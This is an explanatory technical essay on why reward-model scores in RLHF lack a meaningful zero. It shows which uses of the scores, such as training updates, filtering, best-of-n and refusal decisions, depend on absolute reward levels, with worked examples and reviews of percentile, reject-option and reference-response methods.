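# Which decisions depend on absolute reward levels when policy-gradient training does not

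## What a constant shift in reward changes and what it leaves alone

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores how good the response is. To train a language model with these scores, AI developers have it write responses to a large set of prompts, score the responses with the reward model, and use a reinforcement-learning algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually build the reward model by taking a language model, adding a small layer that outputs a single number, and fitting it to records of which of two responses people preferred (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

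Scores from a reward model built this way have no natural zero. If someone added 100 to every score for a prompt, the most common training algorithms would still produce the same language model. But the shift can cause problems for many later uses of the scores. A team might keep a sampled response as training data only if it scores above some number. It might return the best of sixteen answers, but have the system refuse or ask a question if even the best one is poor. It might page an engineer when scores drop, or hold back a new model whose scores are too low. Adding 100 would break some of these rules and not affect others. To see which, we start with the algebra of training, where the constant disappears.

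### How the constant drops out of training

Write x for the prompt, y for a complete response, r(x, y) for the score, and π(y|x) for the probability that the language model gives response y to prompt x. (Reinforcement learning calls the model in training the *policy*, hence π.) A policy-gradient method moves the model's weights in the direction that raises the average score. For a single prompt that direction is

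E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

Here E is the average over responses sampled from the policy, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that would make response y more likely. The score only multiplies that change. Lambert explains that a positive multiplier makes the response more likely and a negative one less likely.

This looks as if it should depend heavily on where zero lies. If every score for a prompt is positive, then every response the model happens to write gets a push upward, the terrible ones included. What rescues the method is that probabilities have to sum to 1. Suppose someone adds a constant c to every score for the prompt. The extra term in the average is

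c · E[ ∇ log π(y|x) ] = c · Σ π(y|x) · ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x) = c · ∇ Σ π(y|x) = c · ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible responses. The derivative of a logarithm puts π(y|x) in the denominator, the average puts it in front, and the two cancel. What remains is the gradient of a sum that always equals 1, which is zero. The constant c can be different for every prompt, since the argument takes one prompt at a time. It cannot depend on the response.

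Adding a constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates much larger. Suppose a policy has two possible responses, each with probability one half, and a single weight that shifts probability between them, so that ∇ log π is +0.5 for the good response and −0.5 for the bad one. If the good response scores 1 and the bad one 0, the average update is ½ · 1 · 0.5 + ½ · 0 · (−0.5) = 0.25. If we add 10 to both scores, the average update is still ½ · 11 · 0.5 + ½ · 10 · (−0.5) = 2.75 − 2.5 = 0.25. But a single sample now moves the weight by +5.5 or −5, instead of +0.5 or 0. A training step that draws the bad response pushes the model strongly towards it, and only the average over many steps corrects this.

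A constant shift leaves the average update unchanged but adds noise, which practitioners reduce by subtracting a *baseline* from the reward. The baseline is a number b(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. By the same algebra, any such baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so they can choose one that reduces the noise. Baselines date back to REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm, whose name is an acronym in which the O stands for "offset". The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, and its sign determines whether the update makes a response more or less likely.

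Many current methods draw several responses to the same prompt and use their mean reward as the baseline. With this choice the shift cancels exactly, without any appeal to averages over many steps:

(rᵢ + c) − mean(r₁ + c, …, r_G + c) = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Adding a constant c to every reward also raises the group mean by c, so every advantage stays the same. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for reasoning tasks, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which the constant doesn't change. A close relative, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others. This keeps a response's own reward out of its baseline, so the gradient estimate is exactly unbiased. That mean also rises by c, and Lambert shows that the resulting advantages differ from the plain group-mean version only by the factor G/(G − 1), where G is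 the number of responses in the group.

Exact cancellation requires a group of responses to one prompt. A baseline averaged over a mixed batch of prompts removes a constant that all the prompts share, but if each prompt has its own constant, some of it remains as noise. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm behind much early RLHF, uses a second network to predict the reward, so the constant cancels only once that network has learned to predict it.

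RLHF usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with. Call that starting model π₀. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between π and π₀, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets its price. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) takes as the starting point for a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model:

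π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative to zero gives log(π/π₀) = r/β plus a constant, and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 determines the constant. Adding c to every reward multiplies each numerator and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the policy does not change.

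Adding c(x) to the rewards raises the objective by the same amount for every policy, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that two reward functions can agree on the best policies and still rank the others differently. Preserving the whole ranking is therefore a stronger guarantee than preserving the best policies, and it matters because real training runs stop short of the optimum.

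One assumption behind these results is that the responses come from the current policy. Training systems often reuse responses from an older version of the model, and the average of ∇ log π over those responses is no longer zero. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses a method that shifts the group-mean baseline by a fixed amount, and finds that on such data the leftover term acts as extra imitation of the older model. A constant added to the rewards still cancels, because the group mean rises with it. But a number fixed in advance does not cancel, such as the minimum acceptable reward that one method analysed in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) uses as a lower limit for the baseline.

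The other assumption is that each prompt gets one complete response with one score. If an agent instead collects reward at every step and can affect when the episode ends, adding a constant to each step's reward can change the best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a grid-world example in which raising the step reward from −1 to +1 makes it optimal to avoid the goal forever.

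### Why comparison data leave the same constant open

If the training algorithm makes no use of the zero, one might still hope that the reward model has learned a sensible one from people's judgments. It has no way to do so from comparisons between answers. The standard assumption about those judgments is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

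σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A gap of 0.4 between two scores means that people pick the higher-scored response about 60% of the time, whether the scores are 3.0 and 2.6 or −0.5 and −0.9. Developers fit the reward model by making the observed choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding a constant to both changes neither the probability nor the gradient. Adding more raters therefore can't determine the constant, and neither can asking them to rank a whole list instead of a pair. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the proof for rankings of any length, where a factor exp(f(x)) appears in the numerator and denominator of every term and cancels.

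*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats responses as points and comparisons as links between them. It shows that if chains of comparisons connect the points, any set of scores that reproduces the choice probabilities is unique up to one additive constant. In the usual preference dataset, raters compare two responses to the same prompt. They aren't asked whether a summary of a news story is better than an answer about tax law. So no comparison links responses to different prompts, and each prompt therefore has its own constant, the *per-prompt offset*. As Zhao puts it, the zero level is "arbitrary for each prompt".

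A reward model still returns a definite number, but its offset is arbitrary. It depends on the initial weights, what the network has learned about how different prompts look, and other accidents of fitting. Teams sometimes adjust the offset afterwards, and *Direct Preference Optimization* mentions earlier work that normalised rewards to average zero for each prompt. That puts the zero at the average response, which may be excellent or useless. The paper's own method also implies a reward, β · log(π/π₀), which is zero when training has left a response exactly as likely as it was at the start. Both conventions are reasonable, but neither zero marks the point where a response becomes good enough to use. Setting the zero there requires information beyond comparisons among candidate answers, such as a judgment that none of them will do.

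*Direct Preference Optimization* states in two lemmas that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt give the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy. Training can therefore use any of these rewards, so developers never had to decide which reward level counts as zero.

### A test for when the missing constant matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general test. Treat a source of data as a function f that takes the true reward function and produces what a learner gets to observe, in the limit of unlimited data. Treat a use of the reward as another function, g, that takes a reward function and produces whatever someone wants from it: a policy, say, or a list of accepted responses. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data source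 if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

That use passes the test only if all the rewards that fit the data equally well give the same result for it. It then makes no difference which of them the learner ends up with.

Bradley-Terry choices between responses to the same prompt determine the reward only up to an added function of the prompt. This is enough to determine the group-mean advantages and the KL-penalised optimum, as derived above. It doesn't determine which responses pass a rule such as "keep every response that scores above 1.5", because subtracting 2 from every score fits the same choices but changes which responses are kept.

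The same paper also shows that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as that object. The offset therefore can't be recovered from the comparison data, or from a policy trained on them, without additional information. Another result is that, under the Bradley-Terry assumption, erratic raters are more informative than perfectly consistent ones. Erratic raters make more mistakes when two responses are close, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals how large the gap is. If raters always pick the better response, the data contain only the order.

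The same paper describes a case in which comparisons do determine the zero point of the reward. When raters may compare any stretch of behaviour with any other, including an empty one that earns nothing, the choice frequencies determine the reward of every possible step, because the empty stretch gives a known zero to measure from.

Passing the test is a limited guarantee because the test assumes unlimited data and raters who follow the choice model, both of which Skalse and colleagues list as limitations. Failing it is more decisive, since better data of the same kind cannot fix the problem.

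### Two prompts on different scales

Suppose, for example, that a language model writes four answers to each of two prompts. Prompt A is an easy request, and an answer to it is good enough to use if it scores at least 0. Prompt B is an obscure technical question, and all four answers are wrong. The reward model happens to give B a high offset, so an answer to B would need to score at least 3.5 to be good enough. The reward model does not output these *acceptability floors*, and the people running the system don't know them.

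| Answer | Score | Score minus floor | Advantage | Good enough? | Passes a cutoff of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | yes | no |
| A2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes | no |
| A3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | no | no |
| A4 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | no | no |
| B1 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0.6 | no | yes |
| B2 | 2.6 | −0.9 | 0.2 | no | yes |
| B3 | 2.1 | −1.4 | −0.3 | no | yes |
| B4 | 1.9 | −1.6 | −0.5 | no | yes |

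The advantages for prompt B are the same on both scales. The raw scores average 2.4 and the scores measured from the floor average −1.1, and subtracting each mean from its own set of scores gives 0.6, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.5. The KL-penalised optimum is also the same on both scales. If the starting model gives the four answers equal probability and β is 1, the optimum gives them about 41, 28, 17 and 14 percent. Training on prompt B sensibly shifts probability from worse answers to better ones, but this makes B1 and B2 more likely even though both are wrong.

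A positive advantage means only that an answer is better than the model's average answer to the same prompt. For prompt A, the sign of the advantage happens to match acceptability because the mean of the four scores and the floor are both 0. For prompt B, even a wrong answer can have a positive advantage. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and because the scores for B are closer together, the best wrong answer to B gets a larger advantage (about 1.40) than the best good answer to A (1.23).

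Filtering training data by raw score, with a cutoff of 1.5, keeps all four bad answers to B and discards both good answers to A. Only two of the eight decisions are right, those on A3 and A4. No cutoff can keep a good answer to A without also keeping every answer to B, because the worst answer to B scores higher than the best answer to A. Pooling the answers and keeping the top half fails for the same reason. A cutoff of 0 on the scores measured from the floor sorts all eight correctly. The reward model had ranked the answers to each prompt correctly, but the filter also needed two numbers, 0 and 3.5, which can't be determined by comparing the eight answers with one another.

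### Four grades of information

The filter fails and the training update succeeds on the same scores because they depend on different properties of those scores. The decisions people base on reward scores fall into four grades, according to the information they require.

Some decisions need only the *order of scores within a prompt*. Picking the best of four answers is one, as long as the system has to return one of them. The system would still pick A1 and B1 if someone added a constant to either prompt's scores, or changed them in any other way that kept their order. Comparisons give this order directly, even when raters never make mistakes.

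Other decisions depend on the *gap* between a candidate's score and the score of a fallback. A fallback is what a system does when it uses none of the candidates, such as refusing, asking a question or passing the case to a person. Suppose the fallback for prompt B is an honest "I don't know" that would score 3.5 on B's scale. Then B1 falls short by 0.5, and the system should admit that it does not know. Adding a constant to all of B's scores, including the fallback's, leaves this gap unchanged. The gap is therefore much easier to learn than an absolute level. Ordinary comparisons within a prompt are enough, provided that raters compared the fallback with real answers. In many datasets they did not, so the reward model's score for "I don't know" is a guess. The size of the gap matters as well as its sign when the fallback uses something the scores leave out, such as a specialist's time. The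 frequency of raters' slips helps to estimate that size.

A rule that applies the same cutoff to every prompt, such as the filter above or an alarm that goes off below a fixed score, needs a zero shared by all prompts. Any per-prompt offset must be removed, but multiplying the scores by a positive factor doesn't affect a cutoff at zero. Knowing how far each answer scores above or below a fallback reply doesn't automatically give a zero that means "acceptable" on every prompt. "I don't know" is a decent reply to an obscure technical question but a poor one to a request for the capital of France, so an answer to the second prompt can beat the fallback and still be bad.

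The most demanding grade is a *calibrated probability of being acceptable*, where calibrated means that about 90% of the answers given a probability of 90% are acceptable. A team needs this if it has promised that no more than 2% of the answers it uses will be unacceptable. A correctly placed zero is not enough, because it shows that A2, with a reward of 0.4, is acceptable, but not whether answers with that reward are unacceptable one time in three or one time in three hundred.

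Learning probabilities requires a different kind of label, which some reward models do train on. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from answers marked correct or incorrect. Their loss depends on the absolute score. A raw output of 0 means a 50% chance of being correct. Adding 2 raises that to 88%, which increases the loss if the true rate is 50%. Such a model can still be badly calibrated on prompts unlike its training prompts, so its probabilities need to be checked against new labels.

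The highest of the four grades does not make the others unnecessary. Two answers may both be 99% likely to be acceptable while one is far better written, and the probability does not help in choosing between them. Labels of "acceptable" and comparisons between answers each contain information the other lacks, and Skalse and colleagues prove that using two such sources together leaves strictly less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone.

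## The view that comparisons within a prompt are enough

One answer to the missing zero is that decisions don't need it. Every decision about a response is a choice between using it and doing something else, which depends only on which option is better. The floor of 3.5 on prompt B matters because below it the system has a better option than answering. If the system can compare the answer with that alternative directly, it doesn't need the number. Liu, Xu and colleagues note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) that fitting a reward model to preferences doesn't require absolute scores either.

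The view also has a practical basis, because fixed cutoffs on raw scores work badly. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) scored 960 responses to each of 100 prompts and found that the median score varied widely from prompt to prompt, even with the same language model and reward model. A single cutoff can therefore go wrong on real prompts as 1.5 did on prompts A and B. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) adds that raw scores aren't comparable across language models or reward models, so a team that replaces its reward model has to find a new cutoff.

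The medians could vary for two reasons, though, and it's impossible to tell which from the medians alone. The reward model may give a prompt an arbitrary offset that raises its median, as with prompt B, or the language model may answer a prompt badly, which lowers its median. A method that removes all variation between prompts removes the real differences in quality along with the arbitrary offsets.

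### Replacing scores with percentiles

The simplest way to avoid an absolute level is to choose only among responses to one prompt, which is enough whenever the system has to return one of them. Some decisions need a threshold as well, such as when to stop drawing more samples. For these, several methods replace the score with its percentile among the model's own responses to the same prompt:

F_x(r) = the probability that a fresh response to prompt x scores below r

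F_x is a cumulative distribution function (CDF), so this replacement is called the CDF transform. Jacobson and colleagues interpret the transformed reward as a win rate, meaning that a response at 0.9 beats a fresh sample from the same model nine times out of ten. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the same quantity, with half credit for ties, and calls it the "calibrated reward". Despite the name, a value of 0.9 does not mean that the response has a 90% chance of being acceptable.

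Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores, or changing them in any other way that keeps their order, leaves the percentiles unchanged. Converting scores to percentiles also gives every prompt the same distribution of values. If ties are rare, 30% of fresh responses fall at or below the 30th percentile, and likewise for every other percentage, so the values spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any prompt or reward model. This lets Jacobson and colleagues use the same penalty for extra samples across different tasks. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same fact in training. The normaliser Z(x) in the KL-penalised optimum ordinarily requires a sum over every possible response, but with percentiles as rewards it equals β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt.

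Kalayci and colleagues turn a percentile into a standard of quality. They take the score at the 99th percentile as a benchmark, κ, and give a response with score v an "acceptance rate" of

min{ 2 · σ(v − κ), 1 }

A response whose score v reaches the benchmark κ gets a rate of 1, and lower scores get lower rates, in line with the Bradley-Terry model. Adding a constant to all scores shifts v and κ equally, so it doesn't change the rate. The rate is described as an approximation to the probability that a user accepts the response.

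The most general argument for relying on comparisons is a theorem. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which ways of evaluating a language model follow from preference data alone, and impose two conditions. With one prompt, one response and one opposing response, the evaluation must rise with the probability that people prefer the response. With a mixture of prompts, responses or opponents, it must weight each one by how often it occurs. They prove that an evaluation meets both conditions only if it has the form

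E[ h( P(y beats y₀ | x) ) ]

where the average runs over prompts x, the model's responses y and an opponent's responses y₀, and h is any increasing function. If h leaves the probability as it is, this is the ordinary win rate. Anyone who wants more than a win rate must therefore add an assumption or some further data.

The theorem doesn't specify the opponent, and the win rate can change a lot with that choice. On prompt B, a system that always returns B1 would win about 64% of comparisons against a random draw from the model's four answers, but about 38% against the "I don't know" that scores 3.5.

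### Whether comparing is more reliable than rating

The view also rests on the claim that raters judge more reliably when they compare two responses than when they rate one alone. Most of the evidence on human raters supports this. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation by marking its errors on its own, by marking errors in two translations side by side, and by simply choosing the better of two. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. From English to German, alpha was 0.23 for single translations, 0.36 for errors marked side by side and 0.24 for the simple choice. From Chinese to English, the figures were 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24. These results are good evidence for showing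 raters two responses at once, but much weaker evidence for recording only which response they prefer, since the larger gains came when the translators still marked the errors in each.

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) found a bigger difference in agreement when crowd workers judged answers written from search results. Five workers judged each of 1,352 pairs, and alpha averaged 0.41 after a correction for careless or less able workers. With the same correction, alpha for ratings on a four-point scale was only 0.21, though the rating test covered just 47 responses. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports more agreement from comparisons. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports mixed results from only five raters. Comparisons took them at most about half as long as ratings, but agreement with the other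 raters rose for some and fell for others.

Results conflict for AI judges, which are language models that score or compare responses in place of people. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) tested reward models for robots against human preferences on 1,000 cases. Its own model reached a rank correlation of 0.55 when comparing and 0.42 when rating, and every model tested did better when comparing.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found no such advantage in ordering. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge 232 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and compared its judgments with human reviewers' scores. The rank correlation was 0.42 when the model rated each paper from 1 to 10, and 0.41 when it compared papers in pairs and the results were combined into Elo ratings, as in chess. But the model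 gave 97% of papers a direct rating between 6 and 8, so with a cutoff of 6 for acceptance, the direct ratings rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6. The Elo ratings rejected 66.4% of them.

Part of the apparent advantage of comparing comes from how the scores were scaled. Elo ratings have no natural scale, so Huang and Zhou stretched them to run from 1 to 10, which guarantees that some papers fall below 6 however good the whole batch is. They then repeated the analysis on all 11,513 scored submissions, setting each method's cutoff to reject 59.5% of papers, the share actually rejected. Direct rating now agreed with the reviewers slightly better than Elo did (a kappa of 0.11 against 0.08, where 0 is chance), at about a quarter of the cost. Neither method was more accurate than rejecting every paper. The direct ratings had ordered the papers as well as the comparisons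 had, but neither method could have supplied the correct cutoff, which came from the reviewers' decisions.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) report the strongest results in favour of rating in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They recorded which of two responses an AI judge preferred, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the responses directly, but in only 9% when it rated each one alone. Ratings might be more stable merely because the scale is coarse, since they tied 85 to 93% of the time on pairs built to be equally good, while comparisons tied 2 to 7% of the time. But in a further test, where one response followed all its formatting instructions and the other broke at least one, making the worse response more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy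 of comparisons and left that of ratings steady. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews earlier work reporting that responses written to trick the judge fool it more easily when it rates them than when it compares them.

Comparisons are also noisy when two responses are close. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, put the same comparison to an AI judge 50 times for each of 29 tasks, using pairs of good responses. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. The same judges' ratings of the two responses differed on average by less than 0.4 points out of 10, so a forced choice can produce a winner where there is hardly any difference. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, show in a simulation and on two sets of human-rated texts that inconsistent verdicts concentrate in close pairs, where a mistake does little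 damage to the overall ranking. This is a good reply for Yagubyan's near-ties, but it doesn't cover the assertive responses that broke their instructions, because those were worse by a margin that simple checks could detect.

On balance, people seem to agree more when they see two responses together, but style influences an AI judge more when it compares responses than when it rates them individually. The studies that favour rating used AI judges from 2024 and 2025, so the size of these effects may differ for current models.

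### Percentiles on prompt B

Suppose the model writes only the four answers to each prompt in the worked example, each with equal probability. The 99th percentile is then the best answer's score, which is 1.0 for prompt A and 3.0 for prompt B. The table gives each answer's percentile, with half credit for ties, and its acceptance rate under the formula of Kalayci and colleagues.

| Answer | Score | Percentile | Acceptance rate | Good enough? |
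|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.0 | 87.5 | 100% | yes |
| A2 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 71% | yes |
| A3 | −0.2 | 37.5 | 46% | no |
| A4 | −1.2 | 12.5 | 20% | no |
| B1 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 100% | no |
| B2 | 2.6 | 62.5 | 80% | no |
| B3 | 2.1 | 37.5 | 58% | no |
| B4 | 1.9 | 12.5 | 50% | no |

A cutoff at the 50th percentile gets six of the eight decisions right, compared with two for the raw cutoff of 1.5. It keeps both good answers to A, but it also keeps B1 and B2, which are wrong. No other percentile cutoff does better, because the two prompts now have identical percentiles. The acceptance rates don't separate good answers from wrong ones either, since B1 gets 100% and B2 gets a higher rate than A2, which is good.

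Drawing more samples doesn't solve this. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the 99th percentile of the model's answers, but if all the answers are bad, the one at the 99th percentile is bad too. The best answer's percentile is largely predictable without seeing the prompt. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best of n responses is on average at n/(n + 1). For sixteen responses, that is the 94th percentile, even if the prompt is impossible.

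A percentile threshold can still work as a test of quality for some prompts. If more than 1% of the model's responses are good, and the reward model ranks all of them above the bad ones, then every response at or above the 99th percentile is good. Prompt B fails this condition because none of the model's responses to it are good. Kalayci and colleagues wanted to match best-of-n sampling with fewer samples, so the model's best responses are a sensible target for them. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge the limit when they discuss rewards that measure correctness in mathematics or code. Those rewards are already comparable across prompts, and applying the CDF transform to them optimises performance relative to each prompt instead of average accuracy.

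### Scoring the fallback as one more candidate

Someone who thinks comparisons are enough can reply that prompt B was missing an option. The system compared wrong answers only with other wrong answers, when it could also have said "I don't know". The remedy is to have the reward model score the fallback, f, alongside the sampled responses and return whichever scores highest:

choose the highest of r(x, y₁), …, r(x, y_n), r(x, f)

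On prompt B, the fallback still scores higher than B1. On prompt A, if "I don't know" scores −1.5, A1 scores higher and the system answers. Both decisions are right, and nobody had to specify a floor. The list can also include a request for clarification or a handover to a person, provided that someone accounts for its drawbacks.

This repair answers the objection from prompt B for the decision about what to return, but it doesn't work for every decision. All four answers to A score above −1.5, so a filter that kept every response better than "I don't know" would put A3 and A4 into the training data, even though they aren't good enough. The alternative to keeping a training example is to leave it out, which isn't a response that a reward model can score.

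Even for the decision about what to return, the repair assumes that the reward model ranks refusals against answers correctly. Comparison data support that ranking only if raters have compared refusals with answers. If they compared answers only with answers and refusals only with refusals, no chain of comparisons connects the two groups. The missing zero is then a problem even within a single prompt, because the difference in reward between refusing and answering is unknown.

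Where raters have made the comparison, their biases matter. The results of Tripathi and colleagues are only indirect evidence, because their experiments compared attempts at a task and were not designed to test refusals. Still, the judges favoured confident phrasing even when the confident response was worse, and an honest "I don't know" is one of the least assertive replies. On prompt B, the fallback leads B1 by only 0.5, so a bias of more than 0.5 towards confident answers would make the system return B1.

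More careful comparisons could reduce that bias, but to prefer "I don't know" to B1, a rater has to recognise that B1 is wrong, and many raters can't do that on an obscure technical question. Comparing two answers doesn't require this, because a rater can often tell which explanation is clearer or more complete without knowing whether either is correct.

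## The view that the reward needs a zero that means acceptable

Raters who compare two answers never have to say whether either one is good enough. People who want the reward to have a meaningful zero think someone should have to make that judgment. If usable answers scored above 0 and unusable ones below 0 on every prompt, a single cutoff could filter training data or identify prompts with no good answer. The scores measured from the floor in the worked example had this property.

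Comparisons among answers to the same prompt don't establish whether any of them is acceptable, so setting the zero requires information beyond those comparisons. Developers can let raters reject every answer, or score answers relative to a fixed response. They can also ask raters to label single responses as good or bad, or to compare answers to different prompts.

### Letting raters reject every answer

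Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an outside option to the usual comparison task. The rater sees J responses and can choose one of them or "none of these". The model of the rater's choice comes from economics. Each option i has a value vᵢ plus a random error, which stands for whatever varies from one judgment to the next, and the rater picks the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of picking option i is

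P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / ( exp(v₀) + exp(v₁) + … + exp(v_J) )

where v₀ is the value of rejecting everything. With only two options this formula, the multinomial logit, is the Bradley-Terry model. Adding a constant to every value, including v₀, still changes nothing. But "none of these" has the same meaning on every prompt, so it can serve as the point to measure from. Write rᵢ = vᵢ − v₀ and divide the top and bottom by exp(v₀):

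P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / ( 1 + exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_J) )

P(none) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_J) )

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the denominators and leaves exp(rᵢ), so

rᵢ = log( P(i) / P(none) )

The reward is now the log-odds of raters choosing the response over rejecting the whole set of responses. It is positive if they choose the response more often than they reject the set. A team can estimate both frequencies from its data, so no free constant remains.

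Suppose raters see B1 and B2 from the worked example, which score −0.5 and −0.9 when measured from the floor. The formula predicts that they choose B1 about 30% of the time, B2 20% and neither 50%. The log of 0.30/0.50 is about −0.5, which matches B1's score. For A1 and A2, the formula predicts that raters choose A1 52% of the time, A2 29% and neither 19%. Under this model, raters reject two acceptable answers almost one time in five, so a single rejection is weak evidence and the zero has to be estimated from the rejection rate.

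The value of rejecting everything can differ between prompts. Rho and Lee interpret it as a threshold that is high for a factual question and lower for a creative one, where small errors matter less. Their model learns the difference r directly and never estimates the threshold. In the worked example, it would learn scores measured from 0 on prompt A and from 3.5 on prompt B without anyone specifying either number.

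The weak point of the derivation is its assumption that errors are independent. If raters accept an answer 62% of the time when they see it alone, its reward is 0.5. If they see two near-copies of it instead, they should still reject both about 38% of the time and split the other 62% between the copies. The formula then gives each copy a reward of log(0.31/0.38), or about −0.2, so an acceptable answer falls below zero. Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable for a fixed prompt but say that correlated alternatives would need a richer model of the errors. Samples from one language model can easily share a mistake or a turn of phrase, so the problem is likely to come up in practice.

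Asking about each response separately avoids this. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) had 20 participants mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, so they could accept all three or none. They accepted 625 of 963 responses, or about two per set. If they could have chosen only one per set, the study would have recorded at most 321 acceptable responses and missed at least 304 others.

Rho and Lee trained their reward model on simulated choices and then used it to decide when to stop drawing samples. A sentiment classifier scored continuations of film reviews, the program added random errors, and rejection had a value of 0 on every prompt. The simulated raters therefore followed the choice model exactly and applied the same standard to every prompt. The experiment does not show whether people would use the reject option this consistently.

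### Measuring from a reference response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead choose a reference response for each prompt and call a response good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. They begin with what training should achieve. A sensible target is the starting model's own distribution of responses, restricted to the good ones. By Bayes' rule,

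p(y | x, good) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y)

The KL-penalised optimum has almost the same form. If training uses a reward u and β is 1, the optimum is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(u). The two match if exp(u) equals P(good | x, y), so u should be the log of the probability that the response is good. (Other values of β only change how strongly training favours good responses.) Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of beating the reference is σ(r − r_ref), which gives

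u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

This curve is close to a straight line with slope 1 far below the reference, so an extra point of reward there raises its value by about one point. The curve flattens out far above the reference, where an extra point adds almost nothing.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. The responses' raw rewards differ by about 2.3, so training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is only about 1.01. If the reference is already good, people would barely notice the difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

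The flattening also makes the per-prompt offset matter, because adding a constant before a non-linear transform moves the responses to a part of the curve with a different slope. B1 and B4 differ by 1.1 whatever the offset. Transforming their raw scores, 3.0 and 1.9, shrinks that gap to about 0.09, whereas transforming their scores measured from the floor, −0.5 and −1.6, leaves a gap of about 0.81. With the raw scores, training barely favors B1 over B4, because the transform treats all four wrong answers as if they were already excellent.

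Wang, Nagpal and colleagues confirmed this with an ablation, which tests the parts of a method separately. Subtracting only the reference score did not change performance, as expected from the algebra of training. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference, which puts the zero at the same raw score for every prompt, performed worse than ordinary training. The full transform beat raw rewards at every distance from the starting model, according to both a larger reward model and a separate AI judge.

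A zero also helps when a response has to be good in two respects at once. Suppose one response beats the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw log-odds have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither. If the two judgments are independent, the first response has a 0.81 probability of being good in both respects and the second about 0.45, and the sum of the transformed rewards favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

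Whether zero means acceptable depends on the choice of reference. For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use variations of "I can't answer that". Such a refusal is about as harmless as a reply can be, so an equally harmless answer would win about half the comparisons and score close to 0. An acceptance cutoff at 0 would be strict, because small errors in the reward model would lead to many harmless answers being rejected.

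A refusal is rarely helpful, so they set the zero for helpfulness at the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, estimated from 64 samples per prompt. Like any percentile threshold, this zero depends on what the model can do, not on what the user needs. On prompt B it falls at the score of B1, which is wrong. It also changes with the starting model.

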